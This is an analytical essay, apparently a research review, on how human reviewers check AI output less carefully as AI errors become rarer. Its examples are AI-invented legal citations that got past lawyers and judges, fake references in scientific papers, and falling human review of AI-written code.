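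Better AI usually makes each output safer, but not always. If the same reviewer's AI improves from erring in 30% of outputs to erring in 10%, the undetected-error rate rises from 0.57% to 0.81%. At 30%, the reviewer is so suspicious that they send back more than half of the good outputs and catch nearly every bad one. At 10%, they are less strict, so more errors get through. Below about 9%, the undetected-error rate falls with every further improvement.

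Naito uses nearly the same formula for total undetected errors and adds that institutions see and respond to only the errors that reviewers catch. In the worked example, the reviewer catches 92 errors, then 58, then 17. A manager who tracked these corrections might reasonably think that quality had improved, even though the number of errors reaching clients had risen from 8 to 83.

The hundredfold growth in volume is an assumption made to keep the arithmetic clear. In the first step, where the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, total undetected errors rise if volume grows more than 1.9-fold. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. At the top of that range, the total would stay about the same. Naito also mentions that the Japan Patent Office received about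 2.7 times as many applications in December 2025 as in the previous month, a rise that the trade press linked to AI drafting. That would be enough to raise the total, but it was only one month, and nobody has shown that the error rate in patent applications fell at the same time.

### When the reviewer chooses how long to look

The ideal reviewer above looks at every output equally hard and only changes how much evidence to demand. Real reviewers also decide how long to spend. Lijo calculates the best amount of time to spend under the search curve, in which finding an error takes five minutes on average. In the main example, an error takes 600 minutes to fix if it gets through and 10 if the reviewer catches it, so catching it saves 590 minutes.

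An extra minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. If an error remains, that minute has a one-in-five chance of catching it, and catching it saves 590 minutes. The break-even chance that an error remains is therefore 5/590, or 0.85%. If the AI's error rate starts above that, a well-informed reviewer checks until the undetected-error rate falls to 0.85%, however high it was at the start. If the AI errs in fewer than 0.85% of outputs, checking isn't worth the time.

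| AI error rate | Outputs | Checking time per output | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 12.3 min | 8.5 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.8 min | 85 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | none | 100 |

In this model, cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% makes the work much faster but leaves each output just as likely to contain an undetected error, so the total number of undetected errors grows in proportion to volume. In the signal-detection model, more of the improvement reaches the user, but in both models the total rises about tenfold or more over the two steps. If a reviewer needed one minute instead of five to find an error, the undetected-error rate would settle lower, at 0.17%.

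Lijo reports that the flat rate drifts if the search curve has a different shape or if the reviewer stops at the first error found. When the reviewer stops at the first error, the undetected-error rate rises from 0.60% to 0.84% as the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 2%, so each reviewed output gets slightly worse as the AI improves. Lijo's experiment, in which one AI model checked another's figures against company filings, did not reproduce the floor. Nine lookups covered every figure in a brief, and when the reviewer knew that the drafter erred in 10% of briefs or more, it used all nine and no errors got through. A short document with a fixed list of facts may not have a floor, but a long contract or a large codebase probably does.

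### Sensible and harmful decline

So part of the decline in checking is a sensible response to rarity. Evans and colleagues, who planted the cancers in the radiologists' ordinary workload, compare it to seeing a flying saucer. A person who thinks they have seen one is probably wrong and is right to want more evidence. The researchers doubt that this caution works as well in medical screening, where the rare thing matters a great deal.

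Checking less is sensible if the reviewer knows roughly how often the AI errs, counts all the harm a missed error would do (including to other people) and cuts checking no further than the error rate and that harm justify. Cutting it further is harmful. An observer may be unable to tell the two apart, since in both cases the reviewer spends less time and rejects less.

In Lijo's model, underestimating the AI's error rate loses more time than overestimating it, so a reviewer who is unsure of the rate should lean towards a higher estimate. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of outputs but the reviewer believes it errs in 1%. The reviewer checks each output for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. This saves 11.5 minutes of checking per output, but after the time spent dealing with the extra errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes.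 Believing that the AI is ten times worse than it is adds 11.5 minutes of unnecessary checking but prevents some errors, for a net loss of only 7 minutes.

The same tenfold underestimate matters much less with a better AI. If the true error rate is 1% and the reviewer believes it is 0.1%, they skip a 50-second check that would have prevented very little, and the net loss is a few seconds per output. Under these assumptions, misplaced trust does the most harm while the AI still errs often. If an undetected error were a hundred times as harmful, a thorough check would still be worth making at 1%, and misplaced trust would do a lot of harm there too.

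In the experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo told some of them that the drafter erred in 3% of briefs when the true rate was 30%. These reviewers looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer knew the true rate. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so errors got through only when the reviewer had not looked up such a line. People may behave differently, and the prompt gave the AI explicit costs to calculate with.

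### Tired reviewers and subtler errors

The ideal reviewer had a d′ of 2 and never lost concentration. The table shows what happens to the same 100 errors when those assumptions change. In each row, the reviewer still sets the criterion that suits their sensitivity.

| Reviewer | Let through at 10% | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2 throughout | 8 | 42 | 83 |
| Same, but one output in ten goes through without a proper look | 17 | 48 | 85 |
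| d′ falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1 as the errors get subtler | 8 | 62 | 100 |
| d′ of 1 throughout | 10 | 86 | 100 |

Vigilance research supports lapses of attention better than dulled perception as an explanation for missed errors. When the AI errs in 10% of outputs, these lapses double the number of errors the reviewer lets through. At an error rate of 0.1%, they make little difference because the reviewer would catch very few errors even without them. Rest breaks and shorter shifts therefore help most while the AI is still fairly unreliable.

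Lower sensitivity matters more. When 10% of outputs contain errors, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 catches almost as many of them as the better reviewer does, but only by sending back 62% of the good outputs. At 1%, rejecting so many good outputs is no longer worthwhile, and the reviewer misses 86% of errors. At 0.1%, the best policy is to accept practically everything. A d′ of 1 is realistic for some work, since the teaching-video experts in *EduPanel* had roughly that sensitivity.

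Better AI may make errors that are harder to see, but this is less certain. It's plausible because developers and automated tests tend to remove the obvious mistakes first, and the teaching experts caught fewer of the small errors than of the large ones. But to settle it, the same reviewers would have to check the work of several generations of one AI system, and there seems to be no such study. A newer system might also make its work easier to check, for instance by linking each claim to its source, which would raise d′.

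Adding reviewers helps less as AI errors become rarer, and can let more errors through if the majority decides. If three independent reviewers with a d′ of 2 vote, the number of errors let through out of every 100 falls from 8 to 2 when the AI errs in 10% of outputs, and from 42 to 38 when it errs in 1%. At 0.1% it rises from 83 to 92, because each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to catch it, and a majority is even more likely to miss it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern in real judgements. Pooling more people's answers reduced misses in almost every condition, but not in the one where targets were rare and individuals already missed more than half of them. If the group instead rejected an output whenever any member objected, three reviewers would let through 57 of every 100 errors at 0.1%, but would send back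 about three times as many good outputs as a single reviewer would. Real reviewers who look at the same page tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

### Errors that are rare and serious

The calculations so far treat every error as equally bad. Keeping the miss rate at 8% would be justified only if a missed error were as bad as 20 false alarms when the AI errs in 10% of outputs, 220 at 1% and about 2,200 at 0.1%. Those ratios may be reasonable for an error that could kill a patient or expose a bank's customers. But the reviewer would still have to send back 27% of the good outputs, and few organisations would put up with that for long.

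Better AI may also reduce minor errors faster than serious ones. Suppose that among 1,000 outputs, an AI makes 90 minor errors, each as bad as 10 false alarms, and 10 serious ones, each as bad as 110. The average error is as bad as 20 false alarms, so the reviewer misses 8% of each kind, including 0.8 serious errors. A better AI makes only the 10 serious errors. A reviewer who realises every remaining error is serious will miss 15% of them, or 1.5 per 1,000 outputs. One who still thinks the average error is as bad as 20 false alarms will miss 42%, or 4.2 per 1,000.

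In this example, the AI makes a tenth as many errors as before and no new serious ones, yet more of the serious errors get through. The reviewer had caught some of them because the minor errors gave a reason to be suspicious. The example assumes that both kinds of error look equally suspicious, which may be too pessimistic. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports driving experiments in which people missed fewer hazards when the hazards were more dangerous. But they missed dangerous hazards more often when hazards were rare, so severity offers only partial protection.

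### With the miss rates people have shown

All of these reviewers behave ideally, given what they know. The baggage-style search by Wolfe and colleagues gives miss rates for real people at 50%, 10% and 1% prevalence. The table applies those rates to the same 100 errors.

| AI error rate | Outputs | Miss rate | Errors let through | Undetected-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 7% | 7 | 3.5% |
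| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 16 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 30% | 30 | 0.30% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 44% to 73% | 44 to 73 | 0.044% to 0.073% |

The experiment did not test prevalence as low as 0.1%, so the last row is a guess based on two figures. The 44% extends the measured trend, in which the miss rate rises by about 13 or 14 percentage points for each tenfold fall in prevalence. Mitroff and Biggs also found a logarithmic relationship between rarity and detection in the luggage game. The 73% is the share of ultra-rare items that players of that game missed.

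If the miss rate does climb by a fixed number of points each time errors become ten times rarer, the climb can never cancel out the fall in the error rate. Each tenfold improvement in this range then makes an output five to seven times less likely to contain an error the reviewer missed, a larger gain than the ideal reviewer gave in the step from 10% to 1%. The total number of missed errors still rises with volume, but more slowly. It roughly doubles in that step, compared with a fivefold rise for the ideal reviewer.

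Real people lose less than an ideal reviewer does, partly because they start out worse, missing 16% at 10% prevalence where the ideal reviewer misses 8%. They also seem to adjust their criterion less than the formula recommends. Evans and colleagues' study of radiologists allows a rough test of this, because it reported false alarms as well as misses. Running the formula backwards gives the value of *R* at which the radiologists' decisions would have been ideal. In the clinic, at about 1% prevalence, they acted as if a missed cancer were 80 times as bad as a needless recall. If they were relying on the usual prevalence of 0.3%, the ratio was about 270. In the test sitting, where half of the women had cancer, the ratio was only 1.7.

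The radiologists' view of cancer would not have changed that much in nine months. They may have cared less about misses in a test that affected no patients, but a simpler explanation is that people shift their criterion in the right direction but not nearly far enough. It is therefore hard to blame the 30% of cancers they missed in the clinic simply on a failure of attention. With the sensitivity they had there, missing fewer cancers would have meant recalling more than the 20% of healthy women's cases that they already flagged. Wolfe nevertheless thinks that the rarity of cancer may account for perhaps half of the errors in breast screening, and that fewer false alarms do not easily make up for the extra misses.

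An organisation could apply the same test to its own reviewers if it knew their miss rate, their false-alarm rate and the AI's error rate. If the implied *R* were 5 for work where a missed error does as much harm as 500 needless rejections, checking would have declined too far, even if every reviewer felt they were being careful.

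## Why did invented legal citations get past lawyers and courts?

An invented court decision should be one of the easiest AI errors to catch. A language model drafting a legal brief can make up a case with a plausible name, court and page number, but anyone with a legal database can usually find out within a minute whether the case exists. This check gives the right answer for nearly every case, real or invented, so a reviewer who runs it can tell the two apart far better (with a far higher d′) than a radiologist reading mammograms can tell cancer from healthy tissue.

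Lawyers have still filed invented cases. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

### Three rounds of AI review

In a trademark dispute in the same court, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence brief did not exist. The lawyer, Steven Feldman, had given up a research subscription because of its cost. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the main legal databases, at a bar association library, but told the court he "didn't have the time" to go.

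Feldman found cases through Google and vLex, a research tool with some AI functions. He then ran some of his arguments through vLex, put the brief through an AI citation checker called Paxton, and ran it through AI once more. He agreed with Failla that he had not fully cite-checked the brief himself. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken the errors for corrections. Failla did not believe this, and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never verified them.

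Fourteen of the 60 citations were fake, so rarity can't explain why he missed them. A lawyer who looked up five at random would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one fake, and looking up ten would have raised that to about 95%.

Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of the errors two days after the filing. Feldman asked MacMull to check the next draft, and MacMull refused. Feldman's written apology to the court then included a quotation attributed to *Mata* that came from an article about the case, and a later brief cited another case that did not exist. Failla struck Feldman's filings and entered judgment against his client. In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the fakes, according to the National Law Review (2026).

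### More people, same result

Feldman practised alone. In other cases several people had the chance to look up the citations, and none of them did.

The opening brief in *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal, cited two cases that do not exist and quoted words no court had written. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in March 2026. The lawyer who filed the brief was a former chief federal immigration judge, according to *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026). She denied using AI and thought she had copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. The judges found her denial plausible. If she was right, the fake material may have come from someone else's AI draft and spread by copying, which a rule about disclosing AI use would not have caught.

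The government's lawyers also missed the fakes, and the judges wrote that this "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". The fakes mainly supported the standard of review, which is how closely an appeals court should examine the earlier decision. Nobody disputed that standard, so the government's lawyers had little reason to look up the citations. Opponents do catch fakes when they have reason to look. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes a bankruptcy case in which opponents spotted invented citations in an emergency motion.

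A second lawyer's signature can also add very little protection. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, a Delaware lawyer serving as local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway, Keckley (2026) reports. The judge may have been fair to spare him, but if he had no time to check the brief, he was rubber-stamping it.

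Judges have made the same mistake. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) covers two federal judges whom Senator Charles Grassley called out over faulty rulings. One was Henry Wingate, who in July 2025 temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in schools. His order named 11 plaintiffs and two defendants who were never parties to the case, according to Arrington's *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (2026).

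In a letter about the order, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it, and that his chambers had then published an early version without the usual reviews, which include cite-checking. He called this "a lapse in human oversight".

The skipped review explains how the errors in the first order got through, but not the one in its replacement. Wingate issued a corrected version three days later and then based a longer-lasting injunction on it. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted at length in Hot Air's partisan blog post *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the corrected order still cited a non-existent case, and this came out only at oral argument on appeal. In October 2026 the appeals court threw out the injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

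| Document | Who could have looked up the citations | Who exposed the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Flycatcher brief | Its author, who used three rounds of AI review | Another defendant's lawyer |
| Dec brief | Its author and the government's lawyers | The appeals judges |
| Delaware brief | Three lawyers on the same side | The court |
| Corrected Mississippi order | The judge, his clerks and the lawyers on both sides | Someone at oral argument on appeal |

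An Oklahoma judge who had used ChatGPT for research admitted that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on invented authorities.

### Checks that nobody made

These failures look different from those in the radar and mammogram studies, where people examined the evidence and missed something. Failla rejected Feldman's claim that he had looked up one case and picked the wrong search result, and neither Dec's lawyer nor Wingate claimed to have looked up the fakes. If a lookup exposes almost every invented case, the miss rate is roughly the share of invented cases that nobody looks up. Reading the brief more attentively would barely lower that rate, because an invented citation looks like a real one on the page.

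The people involved mostly blamed a lack of time. Feldman said he had no time for the library, Dec's lawyer said her firm's caseload had expanded dramatically, and Wingate mentioned his "very busy docket". All three were answering to people who could criticise or punish them, so their accounts may be self-serving. Deference probably contributed too. People in experiments check a system less when it is usually right, and Feldman said he "trusted" the full citations that vLex sometimes gave him.

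Several signatories should catch more fake citations than one, but probably far fewer than if each checked independently. If four people each independently skip the lookup half the time, all four skip it only one time in 16. But lawyers on the same case share a deadline, and each can assume that somebody else has checked, so their omissions are probably linked. Court decisions can't show how often extra signatories fail to catch a fake, because judges don't hear about the ones a second lawyer catches before filing.

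### What the count can and can't show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 and 1,398 in early May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

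The total is still growing, but new cases seem to be arriving more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. Earlier in the year, cases had seemed to be increasing. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reported 574 cases in the United States in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

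Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, if they cover the whole database. The database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so the count for that period later grew by about a third. If the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500 decisions, more than the first quarter has now. The first quarter would grow too, though probably by less because Charlotin has had longer to find its decisions.

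Most of these cases also provide little evidence about professional checking. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Some entries record only a warning, and a few cover alleged but unconfirmed AI use.

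The bigger limitation is that nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, or how many of those they checked. The number of cases in the database is roughly

*N* × *p* × *m* × *q*,

where *N* × *p* × *m* is the earlier formula for undetected errors, here the number of AI-assisted filings that reach a court with invented material in them, and *q* is the share of those that somebody notices and a judge writes about. The database gives only the product. A fall could come from better AI, more careful lawyers or fewer filings, or from judges who no longer think each fake worth writing about.

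Charlotin largely credits improved models and tools, which would mean a lower *p*. He also thinks the number of cases is small, "all things considered". An analysis reported by *Nature* supports him on the models. According to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, it found that the newest models almost never invent academic references. The analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Whether the number of cases is small depends on *q*. In *Dec*, the lawyers on both sides missed two fakes, which would have stayed in the record unnoticed if the judges had not looked.

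As invented cases become rarer, the errors that remain may be harder to catch. LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from court cases, according to Legal Reader's summary of its analysis. About 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Looking up a citation shows whether the case exists, but checking a quotation requires searching the text, and checking a description may require reading the whole judgment. Courts and opponents presumably miss more misdescriptions than inventions, so the true share of misdescriptions is probably higher than 26%. Looking up every citation would have solved most of the problem in *Flycatcher*, but it won't catch a real case cited for a point it doesn't support.

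### Invented references in scientific papers

Invented citations also appear in scientific papers, and researchers have estimated how common they are there. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University used software to compare 21.6 million references, from 500,000 papers published between January 2023 and March 2026, with publication databases. The software flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious, according to *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web.

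The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from 6.3 in 10,000 in 2023 to 23 in 10,000 in early 2026. The software checked only references with a digital identifier, so it would have missed invented references that lacked one. Some of the suspect references may be authors' own mistakes, since the audit can't establish that AI produced them.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, mostly from preprint archives, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025. Preprint and journal moderators caught only a fraction of such errors.

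A scientific reviewer has a much better excuse for skipping this check than Feldman had. In the Columbia sample, about one paper in 800 had a suspect reference, and papers averaged 43 references that the software could check. At a minute per reference, reviewers would spend about 580 hours for every suspect paper they found. Software can do the same work with little human effort, and about six in seven of its flags were correct, so an editor would waste little time on false alarms.

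Yin also found that invented references were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams. If shared responsibility were the main problem, large teams would probably do worse, because each author could leave the checking to someone else. Small teams may instead do worse because they have fewer people to catch fakes, or because they rely more on AI. This is a reason not to blame the failures in court entirely on the number of people who signed.

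### Have sanctions changed behaviour?

When *Mata* made headlines, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Cases involving American lawyers rose roughly fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. The publicity was not enough to prevent this increase, though it may have had some effect, since AI use was also growing.

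Most penalties are modest. Of Vaquill's 587 lawyer entries, 158 included a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. In *Flycatcher*, Failla accepted $575 an hour as a reasonable rate for the attorney who had reported the fakes. If looking up 60 citations takes an hour at that rate, checking saves money only when an unchecked brief has more than a 19% chance of drawing a $3,000 penalty. If a citation checker cuts the work to five minutes, the break-even chance falls to 1.6%.

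This calculation leaves out embarrassment, professional discipline and harm to the client, which can matter far more than a fine. It still suggests that cheap checking could change behaviour more than somewhat larger fines would. The judges in *Dec* pointed out that lawyers can already submit whole briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis for checking, and Hicks describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project.

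Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been candid. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), for example, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. This encourages lawyers to admit a fake citation once someone has found it, but it does less to make them look up the case before filing.

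Even heavy penalties don't stop some lawyers from filing invented citations. In litigation over a company called LiveVideo, a New York court imposed a $10,000 penalty, referred the company's lawyer for discipline and restricted further filings. Invented cases kept appearing, even in the brief opposing further sanctions, and in June 2026 the court awarded another $85,056 in fees and costs, the National Law Review reports. The lawyer admitted that he had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of the motions. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes another case that month, in which lawyers whom a court had caught citing fake cases filed a corrected brief with more of them.

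Sanctions may be more effective than cases like these make them look. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and started checking every citation never appears in the database, while one who ignores a judge's order appears several times.

The mix of errors could help show whether lawyers have become more careful or AI has improved. A lawyer who opens each case to confirm that it exists will also notice some misquotations and misdescriptions, so more checking should reduce those errors as well as invented cases. If models have only stopped inventing cases, misdescriptions should persist and make up a growing share of errors. The legal scholar whose count appears in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) has warned that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond invented material. That fits the explanation that AI has improved, but only a breakdown of the errors by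 quarter could test it.

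## Do engineers still check AI-written code?

Checking code leaves a much fuller record than checking legal citations, because most software teams keep their code on a platform such as GitHub, which stores every comment and approval on a pull request with the reviewer's name and the time. Researchers can use these records to count how often people reviewed a change before merging it, but not to tell how carefully they read it.

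### One company's review records

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. The company did not limit the use of AI coding tools, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In that period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90%.

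By the end, developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84% and overtook the human share within months of the new goal.

The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share with only silent approvals stayed at around half. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume to give rough counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

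| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

In absolute terms, people reviewed more code than before. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, close to what would be expected from 1.5 times as many reviewers commenting at the same rate as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The rest of the extra code went through with no human review, and the amount of unreviewed code grew ninefold.

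The worked examples based on Lijo's search curve assumed that a busier reviewer spends less time on each item. These reviewers instead seem to have kept commenting on a few pull requests and silently approved the rest. In the examples, doubling the load raised the miss rate from 10% to 32%. With the same doubled load, a reviewer who checks half of the items as thoroughly as before and skips the rest would miss 55% of the errors if both halves contained equally many. Selective checking misses fewer errors than spreading time evenly only if the checked half contains more than about three-quarters of the errors.

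### What a silent approval means

Human reviewers could leave fewer comments without rubber-stamping more, if AI tools write cleaner code or an AI reviewer has already removed the small mistakes.

He and colleagues found some evidence against that explanation. After June 2025, pull requests with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. People were also just as likely to review AI-authored code as other code, so the fall in review doesn't seem to have been specific to AI-authored code.

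The researchers take the extra comments as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-authored changes, since rounds of revision did not increase. The extra time is harder to interpret, because a reviewer with twice the load may take longer to come back to a change. The company's queue did slow down. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak and still more than about 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered sooner, because fewer of them went through the slow queue. Late in the period, the company also began using AI review and automatic approval for some pull requests.

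Reviewers have some idea how carefully they read, which records like these can't settle. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company. All had experience of reviewing AI-assisted code, and most had heavy review loads. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, then surveyed developers at the same company in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. The table shows how many respondents met each problem in at least half of cases, and how many thought it had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began.

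| Problem | At least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Someone merged a change before I could review it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

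All of the increases are statistically clear except the last. The survey asked about changes that the respondent had wanted to review, so it would miss changes that nobody wanted to review. That may explain why the last result seems to conflict with the first company's, where the share of pull requests without human review nearly tripled.

Only about one in eleven people who received the survey answered it, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to reply. The comparisons with the past also rely on memory, and each is based on about 240 to 320 people. Still, it matters that nearly half of them said they now fall short of their own standard more often. More than half also said that code review drained them more than before (56%, against 24% who disagreed) and that they had less patience and focus for it (53% against 19%). One interviewee said, "I no longer had patience to sit and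 read line by line". Another said of the people who submit changes, "they want an approval, they don't want a review", and a third interviewee said that many colleagues rubber-stamp pull requests.

Reviewers have also lost a way to decide which code to check closely. One interviewee used to review code less rigorously when its author usually wrote working code. For this interviewee, every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because the reviewer can't tell how much of it the submitter wrote or understood. A colleague's good record is much weaker evidence about code that an agent wrote and the colleague submitted.

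Most respondents (71%, against 14%) said that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. Some interviewees welcomed this, because AI tools now clear up many small issues. This division of labour is sensible if the tools catch the low-level errors. If they don't, a reviewer who reads only for design may let through the kind of silent defect that programmers often missed in the laboratory even when testing the code.

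### AI review has not eased the load

One way to handle a flood of AI-written code is to have AI review it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and 93% had seen an AI reviewer comment on a pull request. But using AI for review was not linked to less trouble keeping up, and respondents who had used it reported slightly more trouble than those who had not. The interviews suggest this is because people who are falling behind turn to AI for help. The survey can't show how far behind they would have been without it.

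Most respondents (78%) thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it had made it worse, and 68% thought it had made them faster. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI, and 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Reviewers who believe this can't sensibly leave the job to AI, however well it actually performs.

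AI review comments also give people something to check besides the AI-written code. When a tool had commented on a pull request, 89% of respondents checked whether the comments were valid. Some comments were subtly wrong, and one interviewee had seen authors change correct code to satisfy them.

### Open-source projects tell a milder story

The two companies may not be typical, but public repositories cover a broader range of projects. Bodkin and colleagues counted reviews in 2,135 public repositories that belong to AI developers or hold larger organisations' AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. A merged pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

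Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group, "fleet operators", because each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. They defined the group by volume alone and did not establish how much of its code AI wrote. The bottom row of the table comes from adding up their monthly counts.

| Merged pull requests | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of AI use | 77% | 79% |
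| Visible sign of AI use | none found | 71% |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% |
| All | 76% | 68% |

The overall review rate fell by eight points, but without the high-volume accounts it was 77% in both periods. The whole fall therefore comes from a few dozen accounts, whose pull requests grew from 5% to 15% of those merged and were reviewed less often than before. Part of the drop in these accounts' review rate reflects which projects entered the data, because their rate was still 44% in June 2026 in projects that were active throughout.

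People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by about eight percentage points in a typical month. This gap appears when every pull request counts equally, which gives the most weight to projects that merge the most code. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each project by its number of regular contributors, the two rates in June 2026 were 78.1% and 78.2%. Developers in most projects therefore seem to review AI-assisted code about as often as other code, and the gap probably comes from projects where few people merge a great deal of code.

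Only 17% of pull requests carried a visible sign of AI use, such as a line that a coding tool adds to its work, and many tools leave none. The group with no visible sign must therefore contain plenty of AI-written code, which could hide a real gap between the two groups.

Bodkin and colleagues also found that reviewers now write fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4.0 comments per 1,000 lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on changes without a sign of AI use and 1.4 on AI-assisted ones. The researchers think this suggests reduced attention, but much of the fall comes from the changes getting longer. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without a sign of AI use and 770 with one. Dividing the researchers' comment totals by the number of changes gives 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and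 1.1 for both kinds of change in June 2026.

So reviewers write about a quarter fewer comments on far longer changes. This matters less if many of the extra lines are in automatically generated files, which the counts include but nobody would normally read. If the extra lines are ordinary code with the usual share of mistakes, reviewers are probably missing more mistakes.

### Do people review what agents submit?

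Other researchers have studied pull requests from coding agents, and their results seem to conflict at first. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) compared merged pull requests from the same popular open-source projects and months, and counted those with no comments from anyone except the author and AI tools.

| Who opened the merged pull request | Number | No comment or review from another person |
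|---|---|---|
| A person, with no known agent | 140,042 | 20% |
| A person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79% |
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 2% |

The bottom two rows differ greatly, although an agent worked on the code in both. Much of the difference may come from who counts as the author. Comments from the person directing an agent count as human feedback if the agent's own account opened the pull request, but if that person opened it, their own reading of the code isn't recorded. The 79% is therefore the share of changes that no second person commented on or reviewed, and some of the people who opened them will have read the code closely.

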